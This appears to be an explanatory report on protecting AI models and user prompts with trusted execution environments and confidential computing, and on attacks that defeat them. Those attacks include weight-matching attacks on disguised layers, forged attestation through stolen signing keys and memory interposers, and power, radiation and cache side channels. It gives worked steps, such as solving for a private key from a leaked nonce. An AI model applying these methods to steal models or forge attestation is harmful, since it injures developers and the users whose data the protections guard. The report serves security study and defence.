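As with the shares in the lending example, no one can learn anything about the input from the 18 and 14, as long as the random numbers are new each time. The TEE must compute steps such as ReLU itself, because the added numbers would no longer cancel if those steps ran outside it.

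The untrusted chip might return a wrong answer, so Slalom also checks the result with a method called Freivalds' algorithm. In the example, the TEE secretly picks two random numbers, 4 and 7, and combines the rows of W in those proportions in advance:

4 × (2, 1) + 7 × (1, 3) = (15, 25), or (15, 2) modulo 23

It then applies this combined row to the numbers it sent, and combines the returned numbers in the same proportions:

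15 × 18 + 2 × 14 = 298, or 22 modulo 23

4 × 4 + 7 × 14 = 114, or 22 modulo 23

The two results agree. If the chip had returned (5, 14), the second result would have been 3, and the TEE would have rejected the answer. A wrong answer has a 1 in 23 chance of passing, which a modulus in the billions makes negligible. The check needs only a few multiplications, whereas recomputing the layer would need one for every weight.

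The blinding is necessary because prompts can be reconstructed from the numbers that a language model would send outside without it. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) did this with almost 80% accuracy in *SpliTEE*. They also point out that Slalom has to round the model's numbers to fit this kind of arithmetic, which loses some accuracy.

Slalom suits a server whose customers want privacy. On a phone, the developer also has to hide the weights, and Saini and colleagues describe several later systems that disguise them. ShadowNet blinds the input as Slalom does and transforms the weights before exposing them, and the TEE reverses both changes in the result. Soter multiplies a layer by a secret number, and the TEE divides the result by that number. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights and keeps the correct order in the TEE.

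### Matching weights by their direction

A list of weights has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Scaling the list changes only its length, and shuffling a layer's lists changes only their order. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions, so each disguised list still points in almost the same direction as its counterpart in the public model.

*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper, used this in an attack called ArrowMatch. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain the attack in detail in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowMatch compares the directions of two arrows by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After matching the arrows, it fits their lengths by training on the protected model's answers. *Game of Arrows* found that five lightweight defences preserved directions and were open to this attack.

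The same paper proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which scales each arrow, adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to each, and then shuffles them. For example, suppose fine-tuning has changed an arrow in the public model from (3, 4, 1) to (3.1, 3.9, 1). The developer multiplies the changed arrow by 5 and then adds 9 times the secret arrow (0, 0, 10), which gives (15.5, 19.5, 95).

| What the attacker compares | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
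|---|---|---|
| Scaled only: (15.5, 19.5, 5) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Scaled and masked: (15.5, 19.5, 95) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Masked, ignoring the third number: (15.5, 19.5) | 1.00 | 0.03 |

After the masking, the arrow looks more like B, so ArrowMatch would pair it wrongly. The correction inside the TEE takes little computation, because the amount grows with the length of the lists and not with the number of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the correction takes roughly 12,000 multiplications per token, while the layer itself takes 16.8 million.

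The table's last row shows the weakness. The secret arrow is the same throughout the layer, so it stretches all the exposed arrows along one line. An attacker who finds that line can ignore it and compare what is left of the arrows. Liu and colleagues' attack, ArrowRevelio, finds the line with singular value decomposition, the technique also used to find a language model's hidden width. It then pairs the arrows one to one, works out each arrow's scale and subtracts the mask. The attack needs the public model and the exposed weights, but no outputs from the protected model.

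ArrowRevelio correctly matched at least 99.92% of the arrows in six tests. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested ArrowCloak with more secret arrows on BERT-base, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. With 64 secret arrows, the stolen copy still agreed with the original 95.53% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, about what guessing would achieve, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the arrows. But correcting for 512 secret arrows in one of BERT's square layers, with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, takes the TEE about 786,000 multiplications per token. Computing the whole layer inside the TEE would take only about 590,000.

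*Game of Arrows* had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. Liu and colleagues show that the argument proceeds in the wrong direction. It rewrites ArrowCloak in the form of Learning with Errors, but an easy problem can often be written as a special case of a hard one. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. A separate paper by Chiang and colleagues, posted in July 2026, also found a flaw in the *Game of Arrows* argument.

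Changing the masks regularly, another common precaution, can help the attacker. Each mask hides a weight list only in certain directions, and a second mask hides different ones, so the two versions together reveal more than either alone. Collapse uses four versions to remove the masks. Zhou and colleagues report that it defeats ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. They propose stronger disguises that withstood Collapse, but they did not adapt the attack to them and do not claim the disguises are secure in general.

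These matching attacks start from the public model that the protected one was built on, so developers who train from scratch or from an unpublished model are much less exposed to them.

### The cost of fresh noise

Slalom's blinding is secure if r is new each time, but then Wr must be calculated each time too. On a phone that hides its weights, only the TEE can do that. Saini and colleagues tested this approach on LLaMA-3 8B, using a version of TransLinkGuard that blinds the input to one large matrix in each layer. Each of these matrices takes up 224 megabytes in the required format, far more memory than TrustZone usually has. With new random numbers for every calculation, the first token took 187 seconds to arrive.

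A shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors in advance, say ten, and store their products with W. For each request, the TEE mixes the ten vectors in random proportions and mixes the stored products in the same proportions. This cut the wait to 3.61 seconds. Across the tests, using fresh noise for each request was 37 to 55 times slower.

The shortcut also breaks the system, because every mixture is built from the same ten vectors and an attacker can learn what the noise looks like and filter it out. In a simplified example, the TEE has one noise vector, adds a random multiple of it to three input numbers and then shuffles the results in a secret order. The phone's owner controls what enters the TEE and sees what comes out.

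1. He sends (0, 0, 0) and gets back (3, 2, −1). This is pure noise, so all noise must be a multiple of it.
2. He sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 5, −2). The 1 is hidden in one of the three positions.
3. Subtracting 1 from the second number leaves (6, 4, −2), which is twice the noise. Subtracting it from either of the others leaves no multiple. The first input has therefore moved to second place.

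Repeating this for the other inputs gives him the secret order, which unlocks the weights. With ten noise vectors, he first needs about ten pure-noise samples, and the rest is the same. For LLaMA-3 8B, the attack took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion parameters took about 100 minutes. Storing more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer.

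The recovered model scored 82.34% on a set of maths problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because the thief no longer needed the TEE. Unlike ArrowMatch, this attack does not require a public model.

The same flaw affects the checks that Soter and TSQP use to detect tampering. Their TEE mixes in test inputs whose correct answers it can calculate, but it builds all of them from a few stored inputs. An attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and alter the other results.

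Saini and colleagues ran these experiments on a server, measuring timings in its TEE and testing the attacks on simulated versions of the protocols. The attacks broke the design, but the researchers did not try them on a product that uses it. The dilemma they describe does not depend on the server, though, and a phone's TEE has less memory, which increases the pressure to reuse noise.

### What app developers can use

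Most phones have TrustZone, but an app developer cannot simply put a model in it, because the phone's maker controls the software in the secure world. The split designs also need a trusted program there, even if only a small one. According to Wang and colleagues, many of these designs don't work with weights stored at low precision, which is how language models fit on phones. TSQP does work with such weights, but only if the model is specially trained.

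The encryption that Apple and Samsung offer to developers protects the stored model and its key, but not the model while it runs. Huang and colleagues say models can also run in protected virtual machines (pKVM), which isolate code from the phone's main operating system. Servers increasingly use hardware that isolates a whole virtual machine, but Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mobile devices did not yet have it. A developer who wants to run the whole model in a phone's TEE therefore needs the phone maker's help.

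## Tests of attested hardware in data centres

Anyone who rents a suitable server can run a whole model inside a TEE, which app developers can rarely do on a phone. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can isolate a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and shares a physical server with others. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (the graphics chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic) extend this protection to their own memory. The protection usually adds little overhead, but since 2025 several teams have broken it with cheap equipment.

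### How a server proves what it is running

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on a cloud company's server without letting the cloud company copy it. The developer uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key until the server has passed attestation. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the procedure for an NVIDIA GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines:

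1. As the virtual machine starts, trusted code from Intel computes hashes of its software. These hashes are called measurements, and any change to the software changes them.
2. A separate isolated program, the quoting enclave, signs a report of the measurements. Its signing key is itself signed with a key that Intel has certified for that processor.
3. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and its own measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. An identity key built into the chip certifies the key that signs the report.
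4. A verifier follows the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificates, and compares the measurements with the values expected for approved software.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which can then load the model.

A customer can demand the same checks before sending private data. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the checks typically happen once, at startup, and do not delay individual requests.

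Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what the hardware encrypts. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds. The processor and GPU encrypt the data and commands that pass between them. When Blackwell GPUs share a large model, they also encrypt the traffic between them. With the previous generation, Hopper, the operator instead assigned a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treated the links between them as private, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

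These measures are meant to keep out the cloud company's administrators, operating system and other customers. The company still starts the virtual machines, assigns the GPUs and, on some Blackwell systems, manages the switches that connect them, so it can always refuse service.

Some administrators may also have access that the hardware does not block. Many companies manage their cloud software with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. Schambach and colleagues' system therefore gives secrets only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and turns off the functions that copy a program's memory.

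### What the protection costs

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of protecting Llama 2 models on Intel processors. They compared TDX with SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter version, alongside results from studies of GPUs.

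| Source | Model | Hardware | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | one Intel processor, SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | one Intel processor, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | four B200 GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | eight B200 GPUs | about 3% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 (397B) | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |
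| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | one H200 GPU | 35.0–62.8% |

Part of the TDX slowdown comes from virtualisation rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine already ran 1.8–5.4% slower than the bare server. Splitting the work between two processors raised the TDX slowdown to 12–24%, partly because the processors encrypt everything they send each other. Chrapek and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, and found a performance loss of 4–8% that shrank as the prompts and batches grew.

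Schambach and colleagues' figures are far higher than the rest, and Asad and Grunseid's experiments suggest that delays in sending instructions to the GPU are the reason. The arithmetic inside the GPU takes almost no extra time, but each instruction takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simplified test, producing one token for each of eight requests required 181 instructions.

| How the software sends the instructions | Protection off | Protection on |
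|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs |
| Recorded in advance and sent as one | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs |

Protection made the first method 2.4 times slower but the second only 4% slower. With real software, one GPU lost 35–39% of its speed in the standard version and under 1% in a corrected version. Schambach and colleagues used a small model and short prompts, so fixed overheads like these would have a large effect on their results. Their losses were largest with one request at a time and smallest with 64, as expected if fixed overheads were responsible, but nobody has rerun their test with the corrected software.

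NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have reason to prefer low figures. But Asad and Grunseid changed only the protection setting between runs on one machine, and they report unflattering results, such as a 10–13% loss when training a model on eight GPUs. They also warn that such tests easily go wrong. One of their early runs showed a 16% loss on a task whose true loss was 2%, because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state.

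Even the worst of these figures is far below the slowdown of 1,000 times or more from computing on encrypted data. However, all the benchmarks measure speed rather than security, which Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume.

### Two services that rely on attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers built with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. As Apple described it at launch, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers the phone has checked can read it. The phone refuses any server whose software does not appear in a public log, which Apple cannot alter without leaving evidence. The servers are designed to keep nothing after they answer, and they have no remote login through which staff could look at a request.

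Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can compare it with the log and search it for flaws. It also lets researchers run the software on a Mac. Researchers cannot examine the chips or the data centres in the same way. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so users have no signature from an independent manufacturer to rely on.

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, uses other companies' processors in confidential mode. Meta says the app checks the server's attestation against a record of approved software that an outside company keeps. Users have to trust the chipmakers as well as Meta's software, and Meta controls physical access to the machines.

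In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found a weakness in how such apps connect to servers, as reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. An attacker can pass on a valid report from a genuine server while diverting the encrypted connection to a compromised machine, so the app verifies one computer but sends its data to another. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Private Processing was among the affected systems.

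### Why repeatable encryption leaks

The operator of a server can also attack the hardware directly, for example with an interposer. This small circuit board fits between a memory module and the rest of the computer and can record all data passing between them. Memory encryption is supposed to make such a recording useless.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

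On Intel and AMD servers, the same data written to the same place in memory always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Suppose a lender's program writes "approved" or "rejected" to one place in memory for each applicant. An observer sees one of two ciphertexts each time, so he can tell which applicants got the same result. If he applies for a loan and is rejected, he learns what both ciphertexts mean and can read everyone else's result without the encryption key.

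Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach that size.

### Stealing the key that signs the reports

Chuang and colleagues used the same principle to steal the key that Intel certifies for each processor. An isolated Intel program holds this key and uses it to sign other keys. Each signature requires a new secret number, k. To save time, the program fills a table with values that anyone could calculate, then looks up one value for each small group of k's digits. The order of these lookups reveals k.

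For example, a program may fill a table with four values, one for each digit from 0 to 3. The observer records the ciphertext of each value as the program writes it.

| Digit | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7F |
| 1 | C2 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | E5 |

If the next three lookups produce 19, E5 and 7F, the base-4 digits of k are 2, 3 and 0, so k = 2 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 0 = 44.

A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

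s × k = h + r × d (modulo n)

where h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key, and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k can therefore solve for d. With n = 101, h = 10, r = 7 and s = 57, the left side is 57 × 44 = 2,508, or 84 modulo 101. That leaves 7 × d = 74, so d is 25, because 7 × 25 = 175, or 74 modulo 101. Real keys are vastly longer, but the team still needed to observe only one signature.

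The attack requires control of the server's operating system as well as a recording device. The team used that control to steer the relevant data to the one memory module they were watching and to pause the program at the right moments. The server's operator could do this, but a rogue technician without administrator's rights could not.

The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's attestation service classed as up to date and fully trusted. The team could use it to sign a report for any software on any computer, even one with no isolation. A developer who received such a report would release the model's decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything. The team demonstrated this kind of deception on a chat service and a programming tool, but did not steal a company's model.

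### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

Chuang and colleagues obtained a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without breaking the GPU's security. The random number in the report proves that the report is new, but not that the GPU is connected to the computer that presents it. An attacker can therefore forward the number to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its report.

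Normally, the software in the confidential virtual machine prevents this by requesting the GPU's report itself and sending data only to the GPU it has checked. The verifier relies on the processor's report to confirm that this software is running. Once an attacker can forge the processor's report, the GPU's report no longer shows where the work takes place. The team passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their programs without any TEE protection.

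### Attacks on older memory, and the manufacturers' response

Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. According to Intel, WireTap reads encrypted memory and builds a dictionary of ciphertexts, much as TEE.fail later did, while Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can read and write data protected by SGX. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, says that its device costs less than 50 euros.

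Intel considers both attacks out of scope. It said in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel took the same position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News reported that AMD also said physical attacks were out of scope and planned no countermeasures, and that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

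This position is consistent, but it leaves customers with less protection than many of them expect. Customers usually buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company, whose staff can open the server. Some designers also overestimate the protection. Schambach and colleagues say that their system withstands attackers who probe its memory, but it relies on Intel's TDX, and Intel does not claim that TDX withstands such attacks. Intel also excludes side-channel attacks from the protection it claims, and Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used such attacks to reconstruct users' prompts with software alone.

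Customers can reduce the risk by finding out where the processor is. Intel suggests that the owner of a server identify it during attestation, so that the customer can judge how well the owner guards it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. These checks help most in networks where anyone can contribute a server, but they require customers to trust the operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

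Fixing the encryption itself would be better, but Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in its existing processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Dropped writes

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, which describes an attack that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. They built an interposer from $159 worth of parts that can make the memory ignore a write. If a program replaces a 5 with an 8 and the interposer drops the write, the program later reads the 5. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is the latest one.

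To drop a write, the device introduces an error into the command and then blocks the memory's error message. The device runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, someone who controls the server's software can carry out the attack remotely.

On TDX, the team used this against the tables that determine which parts of memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted code blanks each new table before use. The team placed their own data in that part of memory in advance and dropped the writes that would have erased it, which gave their virtual machine access to any address. They used this access in two ways:

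- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the server's operator read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation looked normal.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its measurements with those of a trusted one. It then passed attestation, whatever software it contained.

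TDX has an optional stricter setting, cryptographic integrity, which Intel recommends as a defence against attacks like Battering RAM. This setting stops the attack on another customer's machine but not the forged attestation. For a developer protecting a model, the forgery may be worse, because it could cause the key service to release the decryption key.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost |
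|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | records traffic | up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | redirects addresses | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | records traffic | under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | drops writes | $159 in parts |

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models, and no simple software update can stop it. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that physical access is a realistic threat. A rogue employee could install the device, someone could plant it before the server is delivered, or a government could force an operator to install it.

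### Attacks that need no physical access

Some attacks on confidential computing use only software. One, Fabricked, gave a malicious cloud operator full access to virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The operator controls the software that starts the motherboard, which is supposed to lock the settings that route data to memory. A malicious version can skip this step and then misdirect the writes that set up SEV-SNP's access table. The processor still reports that the setup succeeded.

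Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the attack in April 2026 and reported that it worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. It let them forge attestation reports and read a customer's memory. AMD accepted the flaw as a vulnerability because its threat model treats the motherboard's software as untrusted. The company's advisory lists firmware updates for the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors too.

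A flaw that exposes the processor's permanent secrets is harder to repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and read out the secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys. AMD cannot replace the seed with an update because it is stored in the chip's fuses. Someone who has the seed can make an outdated machine appear to be running corrected firmware.

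### What attestation leaves unproven

Even if nobody had broken the hardware, attestation would show only which software a machine had started. If a developer's approved software accidentally writes every prompt to a public log, it will still have the correct measurements and pass. People can look for such flaws if the developer publishes the code, as Apple does, but many companies keep theirs secret. The measurements also don't show whether a model is accurate, biased or carrying a backdoor, because any model can be hashed, harmful or not.

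*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to attest a task's inputs and outputs as well as the identity of the software. The system runs in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. When it performs a task, such as training or testing a model, it hashes the inputs and outputs and adds these hashes to the report that the processor signs. A developer could then prove that a particular model achieved a particular score on a named test without revealing the model. A customer could check that an answer came from the promised model and not a cheaper one.

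Training data are often too large for protected memory, so the system has to fetch records in random order from ordinary storage, where someone could alter them. To detect changes, the system uses a hash of the whole set that, unlike an ordinary hash, does not depend on the order of the records. As a simplified example, suppose three records have the hashes 17, 5 and 40, which add up to 62 in any order. If someone changes the last record and its hash becomes 73, the total becomes 95, which reveals the change. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can find a different set of records with the same total.

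The additional checks slowed common tasks by less than 11%. The team also verified their protocol mathematically with a program called Tamarin. The proof assumes the hardware keeps its keys secret, and the team excludes side channels and physical attacks, including interposers. An attacker with a key stolen through TEE.fail could therefore sign false test scores as easily as any other false report.

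A genuine report still proves only what the system measured. If a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests in a test, the report can establish that this model produced that result on those requests, but not how it will respond to other requests or whether the test was a good one. The person checking the report also needs a trusted authority to say which models, tests and data are acceptable, because the hardware cannot determine that.

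## Measurements of leakage through power, caches and network traffic

An attacker may be able to learn about a model by measuring the time, power or memory its computation uses, without reading its file, breaking its encryption or getting inside its TEE. If any of these amounts depends on a secret, measuring it reveals something about that secret. Cryptographers have used such side channels against encryption keys since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have measured chips to recover models, and have measured network traffic to find out what people discuss with them.

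### How a power reading reveals a weight

A chip stores numbers as ones and zeros. As a rough rule, the power it draws rises with the number of ones in the value it is handling, or with the number of digits that flip when a new value replaces an old one. Suppose a simple chip multiplies each input by a secret weight. An attacker knows the inputs and has narrowed the weight to 3, 5 or 11. For each candidate, he multiplies it by the inputs and counts the ones in the binary form of each product.

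| Input | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 11 | Power measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13.0 |

The reading peaks at input 3, which only a weight of 5 predicts. The correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.99 for 5, −0.14 for 3 and −0.45 for 11. This method, correlation power analysis, also works with the radiation a chip gives off. On a real chip, other activity masks most of the signal, so the attacker may need millions of recordings, known as traces.

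The method can't always tell two candidate weights apart. A weight of 10 would have fitted these readings as well as 5, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end.

### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked small networks on two microcontrollers, the simple processors used in embedded devices. Their attacker could measure the chip's power use, electromagnetic radiation and timing, and knew some of the network's inputs. The recordings showed the number of layers and neurons. Timing identified the activation functions (non-linear steps such as ReLU), because functions that need exponentials and a division take a different amount of time from those that don't. The researchers then found the weights by correlation, to a precision of up to 0.01. They worked layer by layer, using each recovered layer to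 calculate the inputs to the next.

Once an attacker knows the network, the same kind of measurement can reveal its users' inputs. Batina and colleagues recovered an input from a single recording. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues describe an attack that recovers inputs from the radiation of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip built to run neural networks. They point out that such devices often process faces or medical images.

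*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used the Edge TPU's radiation to recover a model's structure. Earlier attacks trained a classifier on recordings of known models, which made it hard to recognise an unfamiliar one. TPUXtract builds its reference recordings during the attack, so it can handle unfamiliar models. The team tested it on three well-known image classifiers, MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. According to NC State, it recovered the type, size and other settings of the layers with 99.91% accuracy. That figure does not cover the model's weights.

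In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) clipped a $3 sensor to a graphics chip's power cable and used the cable's magnetic field to reconstruct the layers of the neural network running on the chip. This works because a network runs its layers one after another, and each kind of layer draws power in its own pattern.

Weights are much harder to recover from a graphics chip, which does many calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, managed it for parts of a network on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. Their attacker needs:

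- the target device, opened up so that a probe can sit right above the chip
- the network's structure
- a second, identical device on which to learn where and when the weights leak
- known inputs and, for weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers, freely chosen ones

Recording the traces took ten days on the older board, and aligning them took another day or two. Finding each weight then took about six minutes. The network has millions of weights, and at that rate one machine would need more than 11 years to find a million. An attacker could spread the work over many machines, and the researchers considered a complete extraction beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

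The table compares these results with a later attack, described in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), on Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for modern AI models.

| Attack | Chip | What it recovered | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | up to 3 million |
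| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | all 288 weights of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

*Kraken* (2026) needs fewer traces because it uses the chip's parallel design. A graphics chip runs its calculations in groups of 32, and many of the calculations in a group use the same weight with different inputs. Earlier attacks predicted the power use of one calculation and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* adds up the predictions for all the calculations that share a weight. It can also combine several moments in the same trace, which in one example reduced the number of traces to little more than 10,000.

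The *Kraken* team also tried replacing the probe with an antenna, placed behind glass 100 centimetres from a desktop graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights that the chip combines at once, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. Some information about the weights therefore reaches that far, but the researchers say exploiting it is not yet practical.

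A thief may not need to steal all of a language model's weights. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which changes only a small part of it, and the thief can download the rest. The attacks on the Jetson boards still don't carry over directly to language models. For 8-bit weights, they isolate one weight at a time by setting most inputs to zero. Someone typing text into a language model can't do that, because the model converts each token to a fixed list of numbers.

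### Why a network is harder to recover than a key

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that deeper layers can need more traces than the first ones, contrary to what the BarraCUDA team, which included some of the same researchers, had expected. They simulated an attacker whose every reading is exactly what the theory predicts. Even with 150,000 traces, this attacker could not recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly, although fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a key for the AES cipher.

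Rounding is one reason an attacker may fail to recover exact weights. Chips store most weights to limited precision, and each calculation rounds its result. If a chip keeps three digits and its running total is 250, adding either 0.312 or 0.313 leaves the total at 250. Two neighbouring weights that produce these numbers leave the same trace, so better equipment cannot tell them apart. The attacker needs other inputs for which the totals differ. Because the attacker uses each recovered weight to find the next, an early mistake can also spoil later results.

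The other reason is that a classifier discards information as it reduces thousands of pixels to a single label. The values in its deeper layers therefore vary less, and correlation depends on variation. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its input so that every intermediate value varies widely. Qaiss and colleagues got much better results with real photographs than with random pixels, which earlier attacks had often used.

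Qaiss and colleagues also questioned the choice of targets. BarraCUDA had attacked networks with random weights instead of trained ones. In one such network, the numbers grew too large for the chip's format by the fourth layer, and recovery failed completely soon afterwards. Success on the first two layers of an untrained network is therefore poor evidence that the attack would work on a finished product. They knew of no attack that had recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model from a device of this kind.

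A thief who only wants a working copy has an easier task. The table shows how many noise-free traces it took to get a copy about as accurate as the original.

| Image classifier | Layers | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | more than 200,000 |

The effort grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights made little difference. A little noise multiplied the number of traces needed by up to a hundred. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. These figures also assume an easier attack, in which the attacker knew the structure and did not have to recover the settings of the normalisation steps between layers.

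Better methods could change this, as *Kraken* did for single layers. An attacker could also use the probe to get only part of the information needed. Qaiss and colleagues describe work by Coqueret and colleagues that uses radiation measurements only to tell whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, and recovers the rest through a mathematical attack on the model's answers. In the earlier attacks on ReLU networks, it was difficult to determine whether a neuron was on or off from the answers alone.

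### Caches and protected memory

An attacker can exploit some side channels using only software on the same machine. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs may share. In Prime+Probe, the attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the model runs, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the model has pushed that data out, so the attacker learns which parts of the cache the model used and when.

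*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used this technique and a similar one against models in the cloud. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, which standard software does in blocks. The number of multiplications and the size of the matrices depend on the layers, so observing the cache activity greatly narrowed down the model's possible structures. The researchers tested two known families of networks, VGG and ResNet.

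DeepCache applies Prime+Probe to models compiled into standalone programs, as in some phone apps. The compiler arranges the calculations to suit the processor's cache, and that arrangement depends on the model's layers. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepCache infers the types of layers, their settings and information about the optimised weights, aiming to reconstruct the model's structure. They also describe an attack by Liu and Wang that identifies the structure of a model running on a phone from its power use. That attack first trains a classifier on recordings of open-source models, so it depends on the target resembling a model the attacker has already measured.

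Both attacks are less useful against phones than they sound. A phone's owner can often copy the decrypted model from memory, which also yields the weights. Malware on someone else's phone would have more use for a side channel, but it would have to run alongside the model and distinguish the model's activity from that of every other app.

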